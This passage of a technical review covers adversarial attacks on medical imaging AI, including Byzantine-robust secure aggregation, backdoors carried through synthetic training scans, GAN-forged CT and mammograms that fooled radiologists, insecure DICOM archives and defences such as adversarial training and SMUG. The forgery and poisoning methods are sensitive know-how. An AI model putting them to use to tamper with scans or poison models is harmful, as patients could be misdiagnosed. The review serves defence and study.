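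Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median separately, so their results do not show that one system can have the benefits of both. To compute the median in its ordinary form, the server must receive every individual update, which is what the privacy attack needs. For future work, they suggest screening updates by their direction, but this would usually require individual updates too.

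Several research groups have tried to reconcile the two:

- **Secret sharing.** *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (2020) splits each update into pieces that reveal nothing alone, and filters out suspicious updates by computing on the pieces. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) takes a similar approach. Both build on Krum, according to *Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024), so neither suits four hospitals.
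- **Clusters.** Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, average updates securely within random groups and then compare the group averages. Four hospitals make only two pairs, and the median of two numbers is their average, so the protection disappears. Each group average also reveals more than the total would.
- **A trusted reference.** The 2024 paper just named builds on a method in which the server judges updates against its own small, clean dataset. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) points out that such a dataset is not always realistic when regulated institutions work together.
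- **Checks on hidden updates.** *Armadillo* (2025) combines secure aggregation with tests that every hidden input must pass. A size limit would stop the value of 5.00 in the example, but not an attacker who returns 0.40.

*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) computes the median itself without revealing the updates. Its protocol repeatedly counts how many participants have a value at or below some number, halving the search interval each time. For the values 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 5.00, the count is three at 4, 2 and 1 but only two at 0.5, and further halving narrows the search to 0.60, the upper of the two middle values. Participants only have to answer yes or no, and secure computation hides even those answers.

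Giskard is meant for thousands of participants or more, and it requires that fewer than a quarter be corrupt. In a group of four, that allows none. It also adds random noise to each count for privacy, with variance $N/2\rho$, where $N$ is the number of counts and $\rho$ the privacy budget. With $N=10$ and $\rho=1$, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10}{2}} \approx 2.2$$

This hardly matters among a million participants, but it would swamp a count that can only run from 0 to 4.

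A small group of hospitals could instead use general-purpose secure computation. Touat and colleagues note that one classical protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest, so a group of four could include one. *Beyond Yao's Millionaires* (2024) finds a median by comparing every pair of hidden values. With four hospitals, that takes six comparisons for each of the MRI-to-CT network's roughly 27 million weights, or about 160 million secure comparisons per round. This is a lot of computation, but it comes from the size of the network, not the number of hospitals.

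*Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"* (2024) examined an earlier scheme of this kind that added the same random number to every participant's value. This preserves the order of the values but also the differences between them, so a second server could learn how the updates were spread. Even a perfect scheme leaks a little information, because each hospital can tell from the output whether its own value lies above or below the median. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) treats this kind of leak as unavoidable.

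FedDetect may offer a compromise that reveals less to the server, since it looks for outliers in one number per hospital instead of the full update. A server could use secure aggregation for the weights and leave a flagged hospital out of the next sum. Jin and Li did not test this combination, and it would work only if hospitals reported their losses honestly and the corruption changed those losses noticeably.

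### GAN-made scans as training data

A poisoned generator can also pass a backdoor to other models through the images it produces. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) poisons a diffusion model so that its synthetic images contain a trigger. A classifier trained on those images acquires the backdoor too, even though the person training it never handles the attacker's original data. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) describes a related attack in which the attacker needs no access to the diffusion model once it is in use.

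Corrupted training data matters for MRI because some federated systems rely on synthetic scans. In *Generative Autoregressive Transformers for Model-Agnostic Federated MRI Reconstruction* (2025), hospitals train their own reconstruction networks partly on synthetic scans that represent the other sites. The paper argues that this approach is less exposed to attacks on training than sharing the weights of a reconstruction network. A poisoned generator could still give every site the same misleading images.

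Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, tested how GAN-made MRI affects another network, though without an attacker. They trained a U-Net on real contrast-enhanced T1-weighted scans from 150 patients and 150 synthetic ones from a GAN that translates between CT and MRI. The U-Net's task was always to outline brain tumours in real scans.

| Synthetic share of training data | Dice | Sensitivity |
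|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| 17% | 0.865 | 0.879 |
| 33% | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.929 |
| 67% | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| 83% | 0.747 | 0.758 |

"Contamination" would describe the study by Li and colleagues better than "poisoning", which is misleading because nobody chose the synthetic scans to cause harm, optimised them against the U-Net or gave them a trigger. When the synthetic scans made up a third of the training data, they made no difference to the Dice score. *Assessment of Using Synthetic Data in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2025) also trains a U-Net on a mix of GAN-made and real MRI, but calls this augmentation and hypothesises that it does no harm and may help.

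A simpler possible cause of the fall at high synthetic shares is the small number of real scans. Only 150 synthetic scans existed, so a training set that was five-sixths synthetic could contain at most 30 real ones. A U-Net trained on 30 real scans alone might have done as badly or worse, which would mean the synthetic scans were harmless or even useful. Li and colleagues compared their mixtures only with the full set of real scans. Training on each mixture's real scans alone would separate the effect of adding synthetic MRI from the effect of having fewer real patients. They also do not explain how the synthetic scans received the tumour outlines that the U-Net needs for training, and wrong outlines could lower the score even if the images were good.

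## Forged scans, human readers and hospital systems

An attacker who can change files in a hospital's image archive can use a separate GAN to alter a finished scan before a doctor reads it, bypassing the hospital's own neural networks.

### A GAN that forges lung scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built such a tool for lung CT from two pix2pix-type GANs, one that adds cancers and one that removes them. Each receives a small cube of the scan with its centre blanked out and fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. The researchers trained the first GAN only on cubes with nodules of at least 10 mm, so it tends to add a large nodule to any cube it receives. They trained the second on cubes with harmless nodules under 3 mm. They also tried CycleGAN, but it could not add realistic cancers in three dimensions.

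Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans at about ten minutes per scan. The first 80 included 30 scans with added cancers, 30 with cancers removed, 10 untouched scans with cancer and 10 without, but the radiologists did not know that any were forged. Mirsky and colleagues then told them about the attack and asked them to find the forgeries among the remaining 20 scans, five of each kind. The table gives the share of forged scans that the radiologists misdiagnosed.

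| Forgery | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

On the untouched scans in the first set, the radiologists found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms, so carelessness does not explain their errors on the altered scans. They also judged that about a third of the patients with added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

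The figures after the warning are much less certain than those before it, because three readers and five scans of each kind give only 15 readings. The 60% is 9 of 15, and the 87% is 13 of 15. The warning clearly helped with added cancers, but the change for removed ones was about one reading. This difference makes sense, because a suspicious reader can examine an added nodule closely, but a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking tissue.

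Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In its detailed results, radiologists who had not been warned missed a removed cancer in 81 of 90 readings, which is 90%, not the reported 94%. The paper also gives success rates of 70% and 90% after the warning, but these appear to be averages that include an AI screening model, which the forgeries fooled every time.

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs a GAN by automatically pasting real nodules into ten healthy scans and mixing these with ten genuine cancer scans. One of the three radiologists recognised all ten forgeries but also called three genuine scans fake. The GAN's near-perfect success, which the paper contrasts with this result, came from readers who did not suspect anything. The radiologist in the pasting test knew to look for forgeries, so the fairer comparison is with the GAN's 60% success rate after readers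 were warned, which is still better than pasting achieved.

#### The hospital test

With the hospital's permission, the researchers also used a medical dummy to show that they could intercept and alter images from a working CT scanner before the images reached the archive. The images crossed the internal network in readable form, even over a connection that was supposed to encrypt them. The archive software's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, confirmed that its customers did not encrypt this traffic, because doing so was not common practice. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the supplier and the hospital's IT staff.

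The test showed that someone could alter a scan between the scanner and the radiologist at one hospital in 2019 or shortly before. It did not extend to patient care, where earlier scans, symptoms or a biopsy might have contradicted a forgery.

#### What this means for MRI

CT-GAN provides no evidence about the robustness of a hospital's MRI network, because the attacker uses the GAN and the hospital doesn't need to have one. The attack by Buğday and colleagues, by contrast, works only by exploiting a weakness in the reconstruction network.

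The access problem also applies to MRI, because MRI and CT scans pass through the same kind of archive, a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), in the same file format, DICOM. It is less clear whether radiologists would believe forged MRI scans. Mirsky and colleagues illustrate their method with brain tumours added to head MRI, but the radiologists in their study did not read those images.

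MRI may be harder to forge convincingly, since an examination usually includes several contrasts of the same anatomy. A tumour that is obvious on the T2-weighted scan but absent from the other contrasts would look odd. But if the hospital uses a translation network to generate one of those contrasts from the forged scan, the network could copy the tumour into the synthetic image. A doctor might then treat that image as independent confirmation.

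### Altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested forged mammograms on a diagnosis model and radiologists. They trained two GANs with U-Net generators on images from 1,284 women, one to insert cancerous tissue and the other to remove it.

The diagnosis model was only moderately accurate on unaltered images, correctly classifying 44 of 74 with cancer and 319 of 364 without. After the GANs altered the 363 images it had classified correctly, the model gave the opposite answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer worked much better than inserting them, changing the answer for 42 of the 44 cancer images, compared with 209 of the 319 cancer-free ones.

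Zhou and colleagues call the altered images adversarial, but the GANs changed the tissue that a diagnosis depends on, whereas FGSM and PGD add small perturbations. If a GAN has erased every sign of a tumour, "no cancer" is a correct reading of the altered image, and a more robust classifier would give the same answer. The 69.1% therefore reflects the quality of the forgeries more than the classifier's sensitivity to tiny changes.

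Five breast radiologists then labeled 436 images, half of them altered, as real, fake or unsure. Next, they studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, each with a picture showing the difference between the two, and labeled 440 new images. They viewed the images at reduced resolution.

| Reader's experience | Fakes recognised: before training | Fakes recognised: after training | Real images recognised: before training | Real images recognised: after training |
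|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues think the training showed promise, but only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly became better at telling real images from fakes. The reader with 13 years recognised more fakes but also mistook about as many additional real images for fakes, which suggests this reader had only become more suspicious. The least experienced reader recognised fewer fakes than before.

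The radiologists did not diagnose the images, so the study cannot show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. A radiologist who missed a forgery might still doubt the finding, especially if earlier mammograms and clinical notes were available.

### Recent studies of synthetic images

A limited literature search found no study in which radiologists read deliberately forged MRI. In the closest study, *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), Wu, Yao and colleagues made synthetic MRI to predict before surgery whether a pituitary tumour was soft or fibrous. Diffusion-weighted MRI helps with this but takes extra time, so they trained a CycleGAN-based network to predict three diffusion-type images from a T2-weighted scan.

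Two neuroradiologists, with 10 and 12 years of experience, each judged 75 real and 75 synthetic images. Together they labelled the image as synthetic in 29 of 150 readings of synthetic images (19%) and 26 of 150 readings of real ones (17%). Their overall accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. They also gave both groups similar average scores for diagnostic confidence, 3.19 out of 4 for synthetic images and 3.26 for real ones.

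This is direct evidence that a translation GAN can make MRI that specialists do not recognise as synthetic. It does not show that an attacker could insert a convincing tumour, because the network was trained to reproduce each patient's real anatomy. The confidence scores are perhaps more worrying than the specialists' failure to recognise synthetic images, because an inaccurate image that looked equally good might receive the same score.

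Synthetic MRI can also be subtly wrong without an attack. *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images* found that synthetic images of brain tumours agreed well with real scans overall but differed slightly inside some lesions. The differences did not appear large enough to alter the tumour's grade. All the synthetic images were less noisy than the real ones, which might help a reader recognise them, though an attacker could add noise.

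Reader studies remain uncommon for the models most likely to produce false tissue. In their review of brain MRI reconstruction, Mai and colleagues linked 39% of studies of generative methods to hallucination, the highest share among the four largest families of methods. Only 11.3% of the generative studies recorded an assessment by readers, and both figures are lower bounds.

#### Evidence from X-rays

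More recent work has tested entirely synthetic X-rays, with mixed results. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones. Group voting raised their accuracy to 96.7%. The study concluded that the generative models of the time could not yet produce highly realistic radiological images.

The result did not hold for newer models. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a larger study in which seventeen radiologists from six countries read X-rays, half of them real and half made by ChatGPT or by RoentGen, a diffusion model for chest X-rays. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% mentioned AI-generated images. Once they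 knew the purpose, they distinguished real from synthetic images with a mean accuracy of 75%, and years of experience made no difference to their accuracy.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested a situation closer to that of a forger who starts from an existing scan. They had two general-purpose image models generate X-rays of a diseased chest from a text description, with or without a real, healthy X-ray to work from. Four radiologists recognised 56.1% of the text-only images as synthetic, but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. The real X-ray probably supplied more believable anatomy and texture than the models could generate from text alone.

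Over both methods, the radiologists recognised 45.0% of synthetic images and wrongly rejected 7.6% of real ones. These rates would be unworkable as a routine check. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 scans in a hospital are forgeries. The radiologists would catch four or five of them and wrongly reject about 7,600 real scans. The share of rejected scans that were actually forged would be

$$\frac{0.45 \times 10}{0.45 \times 10 + 0.076 \times 99{,}990} \approx 0.0006$$

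or about 1 in 1,700. Forgeries of a single lesion might produce different rates from whole synthetic X-rays, but any check with a false-alarm rate of several per cent has this problem when forgeries are rare.

At a European radiology congress in March 2026, the radiologist Renato Cuocolo called his profession the "ultimate security layer", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. He advised doctors to check AI findings against the raw pixels, not only the marks the software draws on top. This is a sensible defence against a diagnostic model that misreads a genuine scan. But if an attacker has changed the pixels, or a reconstruction network has introduced a false structure, checking the pixels may only confirm the error.

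### How exposed hospital systems are

DICOM is both a file format and a protocol for sending images between machines. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that it connects scanners, archives, viewing stations and software that detects disease automatically.

Estimates vary on how many of these systems are open to the internet. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick search. *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (Yazdanmehr, 2023) cites a 2021 count of 45 million image files on more than 2,140 servers in 67 countries. Trend Micro, a security company, counted 3,627 DICOM servers in late 2025.

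BornCity's *DICOM protocol*, an account of Yazdanmehr's survey, states that only 128 servers, less than 1%, had effective controls on who could do what, and that attackers could tamper with more than 39.3 million health records. If 128 is less than 1%, the total must exceed 12,800 servers. That is several times the other counts, so the percentage or the definition of a server may be wrong.

Some apparent DICOM servers are decoys that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, warn that such decoys and other measurement errors inflate published estimates of the number of servers, but still conclude that many real DICOM systems on the internet lack basic security controls.

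The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published advisories on flaws in specific medical imaging systems. Its *Philips Vue PACS (Update A)* reports that older versions of the Philips archive had flaws, including default credentials, that could give an attacker access to the database and affect the integrity of its data. CISA's *Softneta MedDream PACS* describes remotely exploitable flaws in another archive, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. In 2025, CISA also warned of a critical authentication flaw in Orthanc, an open-source DICOM server that hospitals use worldwide, according to SecurityWeek's *Orthanc Server Vulnerability Poses Risk to Medical Data, Healthcare Operations*.

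CISA's *Cybersecurity Alerts & Advisories* includes at least seven entries on medical imaging software dated between 20 March and 17 July 2025. In March 2026, CISA (2026) issued an advisory on Grassroots DICOM, a software library for handling DICOM files. Advisories on another library, pynetdicom, and on the OHIF viewers followed in June, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA ICS Advisories, Additional Alerts, Updates, and Bulletins* (2026). A flaw in a library can matter more than one in a single product because many programs may include the same code.

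Some flaws in an archive only let an attacker read files or crash the system, not forge scans. An attacker who can forge scans still needs to change the right patient's scan before a radiologist reads it. Altering an old scan may still do harm if a doctor later compares it with a new one, for example to judge whether a tumour has grown.

None of the reader studies or server surveys above documents a patient harmed by an adversarially altered scan. The advisories describe opportunities for attack but do not show that anyone used them to forge an image. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because a successful forgery would look like an ordinary finding or missed diagnosis. To detect one, a hospital would need a trustworthy copy of the original or another way to prove that the file had changed, such as a digital signature.

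### What regulators ask of manufacturers

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Before selling one, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, and it must provide updates after the sale. The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends controls such as authentication, encryption and data integrity checks. These controls address the weaknesses that Mirsky and colleagues found more directly than they address adversarial inputs.

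The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software is more specific to machine learning. It lists data poisoning and model evasion, which includes adversarial inputs, among the threats manufacturers should consider. Such guidance contains recommendations and, unlike the statute, does not bind manufacturers.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, manufacturers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial inputs. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale.

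This duty does not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 15 does not specify a perturbation budget, a required attack or a pass mark. A manufacturer could test an MRI network with a single FGSM step and report that it is robust, unless technical standards or the assessing body require a stronger test. The article also applies only to AI systems, so it does not require a hospital to secure an ordinary image archive against someone who forges scans with their own GAN.

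## Training and architectures that reduce sensitivity

The most direct way to make a network resist attacks is to train it on them. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small average error on clean inputs. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a small average error after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f_\theta(y+\delta)-x\|^2\right]$$

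Here $f_\theta$ is a reconstruction network with weights $\theta$, $y$ denotes the measurements, and $x$ is the correct image. For a translation network, $y$ is the source image and $x$ is the target image.

The maximum has no formula when $f_\theta$ is a neural network, so training approximates it with an attack such as PGD. Each batch of images requires several gradient steps to find the perturbations and then one step to update the weights. Training repeats this search for every batch because the worst perturbations change with the weights. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) reports training times for a U-Net that removes noise from colour photographs. With only three attack steps per update, training took 9.7 GPU hours instead of 3.0.

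This defence changes only the network's weights, so an attacker who has the retrained weights doesn't need to know anything else about it. PGD on the retrained network is therefore an informed attack, although it can still be weak if it uses too few steps.

### A second network as the attacker

Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, replaced the repeated search with a second network $P$, which receives the measurements and outputs a perturbation in a single pass. The two networks train against each other:

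$$\min_\theta \max_P \; \mathbb{E}\left[\|f_\theta(y)-x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f_\theta(y+P(y))-x\|^2\right]$$

A further penalty keeps $P(y)$ small. The set-up resembles a GAN, but $P$ produces perturbations instead of images, and the objective has no term for realism. Raj and colleagues trained $f_\theta$ on only clean data for the first epochs, because training diverged if they perturbed the inputs while the network was still almost random.

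Raj and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and celebrity faces, not on MRI. Each face had 12,288 values, which the network had to recover from 1,000 measurements. They attacked each trained network separately, using projected gradient ascent on the measurements. This is a fairly good test because a network could not pass it just by learning to resist $P$. The adversarially trained network had lower worst-case errors than an ordinary network, one with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and one with a built-in limit on its sensitivity. They plotted these errors but did not list the values.

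They also worked out what the method does to a linear network. Suppose that a scan records one detail at full strength and another at only a fraction $r$ of its strength. Exact inversion multiplies the weak signal by $1/r$. If clean and perturbed errors count equally, robust training multiplies it by

$$\frac{r}{r^2+\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With $r = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor drops from 100 to about 2, so an attacker gains much less, but only 2% of the detail's contrast survives. The reduced factor is the Tikhonov factor with $\mu = \varepsilon^2/2$. In this simple case, adversarial training is a form of regularisation whose strength depends on the perturbation budget, with the same trade-off between accuracy and stability. The calculation assumes a single perturbation for all images, which is a weaker attack than a separate perturbation for each image.

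### Retraining on lost features

Calivá and colleagues retrained networks to reproduce the small synthetic features that the networks had previously omitted. Ordinary adversarial training does almost the opposite by teaching a network to ignore small changes in its input.

The study used single-coil knee data from fastMRI, with 973 scans for training and 199 for validation. The two networks were a U-Net and I-RIM, a recurrent network that had won the single-coil fastMRI challenge. The attack placed 11 randomly shaped features, each made of ten connected pixels, at random positions near the centre of a scan and kept the one that the network reproduced worst. A feature counted as lost if the normalised squared error in and around it exceeded 0.25. During retraining, this local error was given ten times the weight of the usual whole-image error.

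For comparison, they also retrained both networks on real abnormalities that a radiologist had marked with boxes. The table gives the share of scans in which the attack succeeded, and the average normalised squared error inside the boxes.

| Network | Features lost, 4× | Features lost, 8× | Error at real abnormalities, 4× | Error at real abnormalities, 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 88.9% | 93.0% | 0.0521 | 0.0923 |
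| U-Net, synthetic features | 3.4% | 13.4% | 0.0528 | 0.0910 |
| U-Net, real abnormalities | 88.1% | 93.0% | 0.0544 | 0.0885 |
| I-RIM | 10.6% | 91.0% | 0.0465 | 0.0709 |
| I-RIM, synthetic features | 0.01% | 2.9% | 0.0457 | 0.0711 |
| I-RIM, real abnormalities | 17.4% | 92.8% | 0.0423 | 0.0642 |

Retraining on synthetic features nearly eliminated the failures it targeted and hardly affected the rest of the image. At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net's SSIM fell only from 0.721 to 0.719. However, the test used the same kind of feature as the training, and its search was weak, with only eleven random tries.

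Training on synthetic features barely improved the reconstruction of real abnormalities. The error inside the boxes around them changed by less than 2%, and rose in two of the four comparisons. Retraining I-RIM on real abnormalities lowered the error by about 9% but made the network slightly worse at reproducing the synthetic features. The two kinds of feature evidently have little in common, and Calivá and colleagues conclude that the synthetic ones need to be more realistic.

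They also report that retraining reduced false negatives by 4.8%, which appears to be a relative figure. On small patches from fourfold accelerated scans, a separate classifier missed 10.26% of abnormal patches with the original U-Net and 9.77% with the retrained one, and the two sets of classifications did not differ significantly. The classifier missed 13.9% on the complete scans, more than on either reconstruction, so its results are weak evidence for a difference of half a percentage point.

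### Training with random noise

A much cheaper method is to add random noise $w$ to the measurements during training and minimise the average error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|f_\theta(y+w)-x\|^2\right]$$

Jittering adds random noise to the network's inputs during training. Krainovic and colleagues found that it took 3.0 GPU hours, the same as ordinary training. They also proved that in one simple case it can produce exactly the same network as adversarial training, even though random noise rarely points in the direction that most increases the error.

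In that case, the task is to remove noise from a complete image, the network is linear, and all possible images lie in a subspace with a large number of dimensions. The best network then discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by a factor $a$ below 1, whether it has to withstand random noise or an attacker. Let the images have a typical norm of 1, and let $s$ be the typical norm of the ordinary measurement noise inside the subspace. The best factors against an attack of size $\varepsilon < 1$ and against added random noise of typical size $v$ inside the subspace are

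$$a_{attack} = \frac{1-\dfrac{\varepsilon s}{\sqrt{1+s^2-\varepsilon^2}}}{1+s^2} \qquad a_{noise} = \frac{1}{1+s^2+v^2}$$

With $s = 0.4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the best factor is 0.76, compared with 0.86 without an attacker. Training on random noise also gives 0.76 if $v$ is about 0.39. The total noise has to be larger still, because much of it falls outside the subspace, where it doesn't affect the output.

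This equivalence fails for reconstruction because the scan measures some directions more strongly than others. An attacker can concentrate on the direction that the network amplifies most, whereas random noise is equally strong in all directions. A single noise level therefore protects some directions too much and others too little. In simulations with linear networks, the resulting gap was usually small.

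Krainovic and colleagues trained U-Nets on single-coil fastMRI knee data at fourfold acceleration. They attacked each network by projected gradient ascent in k-space, with perturbations of up to about 17% of the typical norm of the measurements. Jittering made the U-Net more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than adversarial training did. They reported the MRI scores only in a plot. On noisy photographs, jittering matched adversarial training under attack and was more accurate on unattacked inputs.

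Jittering, which adds noise to the training inputs, requires the developer to choose a noise level for a particular perturbation budget, which an attacker may exceed. At larger budgets, it also produced smoother images than adversarial training did, and smoothing can remove faint lesions.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds noise when the network is in use. The network processes several noisy copies of the same input, and the final output is their average:

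$$g(u) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[f(u+\eta)\right]$$

The noise $\eta$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Krainovic and colleagues point out that if the network $f$ is linear, the noise cancels and the smoothed network $g$ is identical to $f$. Smoothing can therefore help only if the noise is strong enough to reach inputs where the network responds differently.

Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*, found that smoothing a whole MRI reconstruction network was ineffective and smoothed its internal steps instead. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, extended the method to attacks on k-space and to more networks; their journal version dates from 2025. They worked mainly with MoDL, an unrolled network that alternates a denoiser $D$ with a data-consistency step. SMUG makes noisy copies of the current image, denoises each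 copy, averages the results and only then compares the average with the measurements:

$$x^{(j+1)} = \arg\min_x \|Ax-y\|^2 + \lambda\left\|x-\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[D(x^{(j)}+\eta)\right]\right\|^2$$

The denoiser is first trained on noisy, fully sampled scans, then trained further to produce accurate reconstructions and denoised images that change little when noise is added. This training makes the denoiser less likely to magnify the effect of an attacker's change to the measurements $y$, although the change still enters every data-consistency step in full.

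Plain averaging can blur the image. If the denoiser keeps a lesion in six of ten copies, the average shows it at 60% of its contrast. A version called Weighted SMUG uses another small network to give the better copies more weight.

Liang and colleagues also applied SMUG to E2E-VarNet. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels and the SSIM over 64 test images.

| Version of E2E-VarNet | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack |
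|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.83 / 0.912 | 30.15 / 0.882 | 23.78 / 0.742 |
| Whole network smoothed | 32.58 / 0.904 | 30.67 / 0.889 | 24.56 / 0.771 |
| SMUG | 32.64 / 0.907 | 31.24 / 0.895 | 27.85 / 0.821 |
| Weighted SMUG | 32.78 / 0.909 | 31.43 / 0.899 | 28.26 / 0.831 |

The ordinary network lost 9.1 dB under attack, and Weighted SMUG lost 4.5 dB. On clean scans, SMUG was only 0.2 dB worse than the ordinary network, but a difference that small could still reflect a missing lesion.

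Liang and colleagues used MoDL to compare SMUG with adversarial training that took 30 PGD steps per update. The two were about equally accurate on attacked brain scans, but adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean scans considerably more. On knee scans, Weighted SMUG beat adversarial training by more than 1 dB when the attacker could change each k-space value by up to 2% of the largest one. SMUG's advantage held only when this limit was below about 8%. SMUG also lost less accuracy when the number of unrolled steps differed from the eight used in training.

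These scores may overstate SMUG's robustness. Liang and colleagues ran PGD separately against each method, but they do not say whether the attacker averaged gradients over repeated draws of the smoothing noise. The main MoDL tests used only ten PGD steps. If the gradient is noisy, some of those steps do not strengthen the attack, and a longer attack with averaged gradients might degrade the reconstructions more.

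#### What the guarantee covers

For classifiers, randomised smoothing can certify that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. A reconstruction has no label, so Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the output can move. After many unrolled steps with $\lambda = 1$, the change in the output is at most $C\|\delta\|$, where

$$C = \frac{\alpha\|A\|}{1-\dfrac{M\alpha}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}} \qquad \text{provided that} \qquad \sigma > \frac{M\alpha}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

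$M$ is twice the largest possible norm of the denoiser's output, and $\alpha$ is the largest singular value of $(A^HA+I)^{-1}$, which is 1 for an undersampled single-coil scan.

The condition on $\sigma$ is hard to meet. Take an image of 256 × 256 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and a root mean square brightness of 0.25. Its norm is 64, so $M$ is at least 128, and $\sigma$ would have to exceed

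$$\frac{128}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 51$$

That is 51 times the full brightness range at every pixel, which would hide the image. Rescaling brightness does not help, because $M$ changes by the same factor. With weaker noise, the bound grows at every unrolled step and soon becomes meaningless. The case for SMUG therefore depends on its test scores rather than the guarantee.

Even when the condition holds, a stable output can be wrong. For example, as $\sigma$ grows without limit, the denoiser's average output becomes the same for every patient.

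Adding noisy copies also increases reconstruction time. Image quality stopped improving at 10 to 12 copies, and a scan took about 25 seconds to reconstruct.

### Purification with a diffusion model

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the input reaches the main network. It adds random noise to the input, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. If the perturbation does not look like anatomy, the diffusion model may also remove it.

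The added noise cannot do this alone. The perturbation of 0.01 per pixel and the 10 × 10 lesion from the earlier examples have similar norms, 2.56 and 3. Suppose that someone knows exactly what to look for and has to decide whether a noisy image contains it. The best possible test is wrong with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\|\delta\|}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, the test is wrong 10% of the time for the perturbation and 7% for the lesion, so noise strong enough to hide one nearly hides the other. With $\sigma = 0.1$, both remain almost perfectly detectable. Purification therefore depends on what the diffusion model has learned about normal scans. If it has seen few lesions of a certain type, it may remove a real one, and it may keep a perturbation that resembles anatomy.

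The method suits image translation better than reconstruction, because a translation network takes a finished scan as input, and diffusion models train on similar scans. An image computed from undersampled k-space contains aliasing. A diffusion model would probably suppress this aliasing too, changing the image in ways that the reconstruction network has not learned to handle.

The diffusion model can also do the reconstruction itself. Each denoising step may weaken the perturbation, but each correction towards the measured k-space can bring it back. Liang and colleagues tested one method that takes this approach, Score-MRI. Its PSNR was slightly below SMUG's on attacked brain scans and more than 1 dB below Weighted SMUG's on attacked knee scans at the 2% budget. It was also less accurate on clean scans and took nearly five minutes per scan. They do not explain how they computed gradients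 through its 150 random steps, so its scores under attack may overstate its robustness. Han and colleagues' tests with transferred perturbations are separate evidence that diffusion reconstruction is vulnerable.

An attacker may not know that a hospital uses a purifier. Testing against an attacker who does know is possible but takes a lot of computation, because every gradient has to pass through the diffusion model.

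### Limits built into the network

A developer can also limit how much a network amplifies changes in its input. If layer $i$ multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most $L_i$, the whole network multiplies it by at most $L_1L_2\cdots L_k$. Raj and colleagues tested a Parseval network, which is trained with a penalty that pushes every $L_i$ towards 1 or less. The penalty encourages this limit but does not enforce it, and the network was less robust than their adversarially trained one.

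A limit of 1 on the whole network would be too strict for undersampled MRI. For the barely measured lesion in the earlier example, it would force an error of at least 0.495, about half the lesion's norm.

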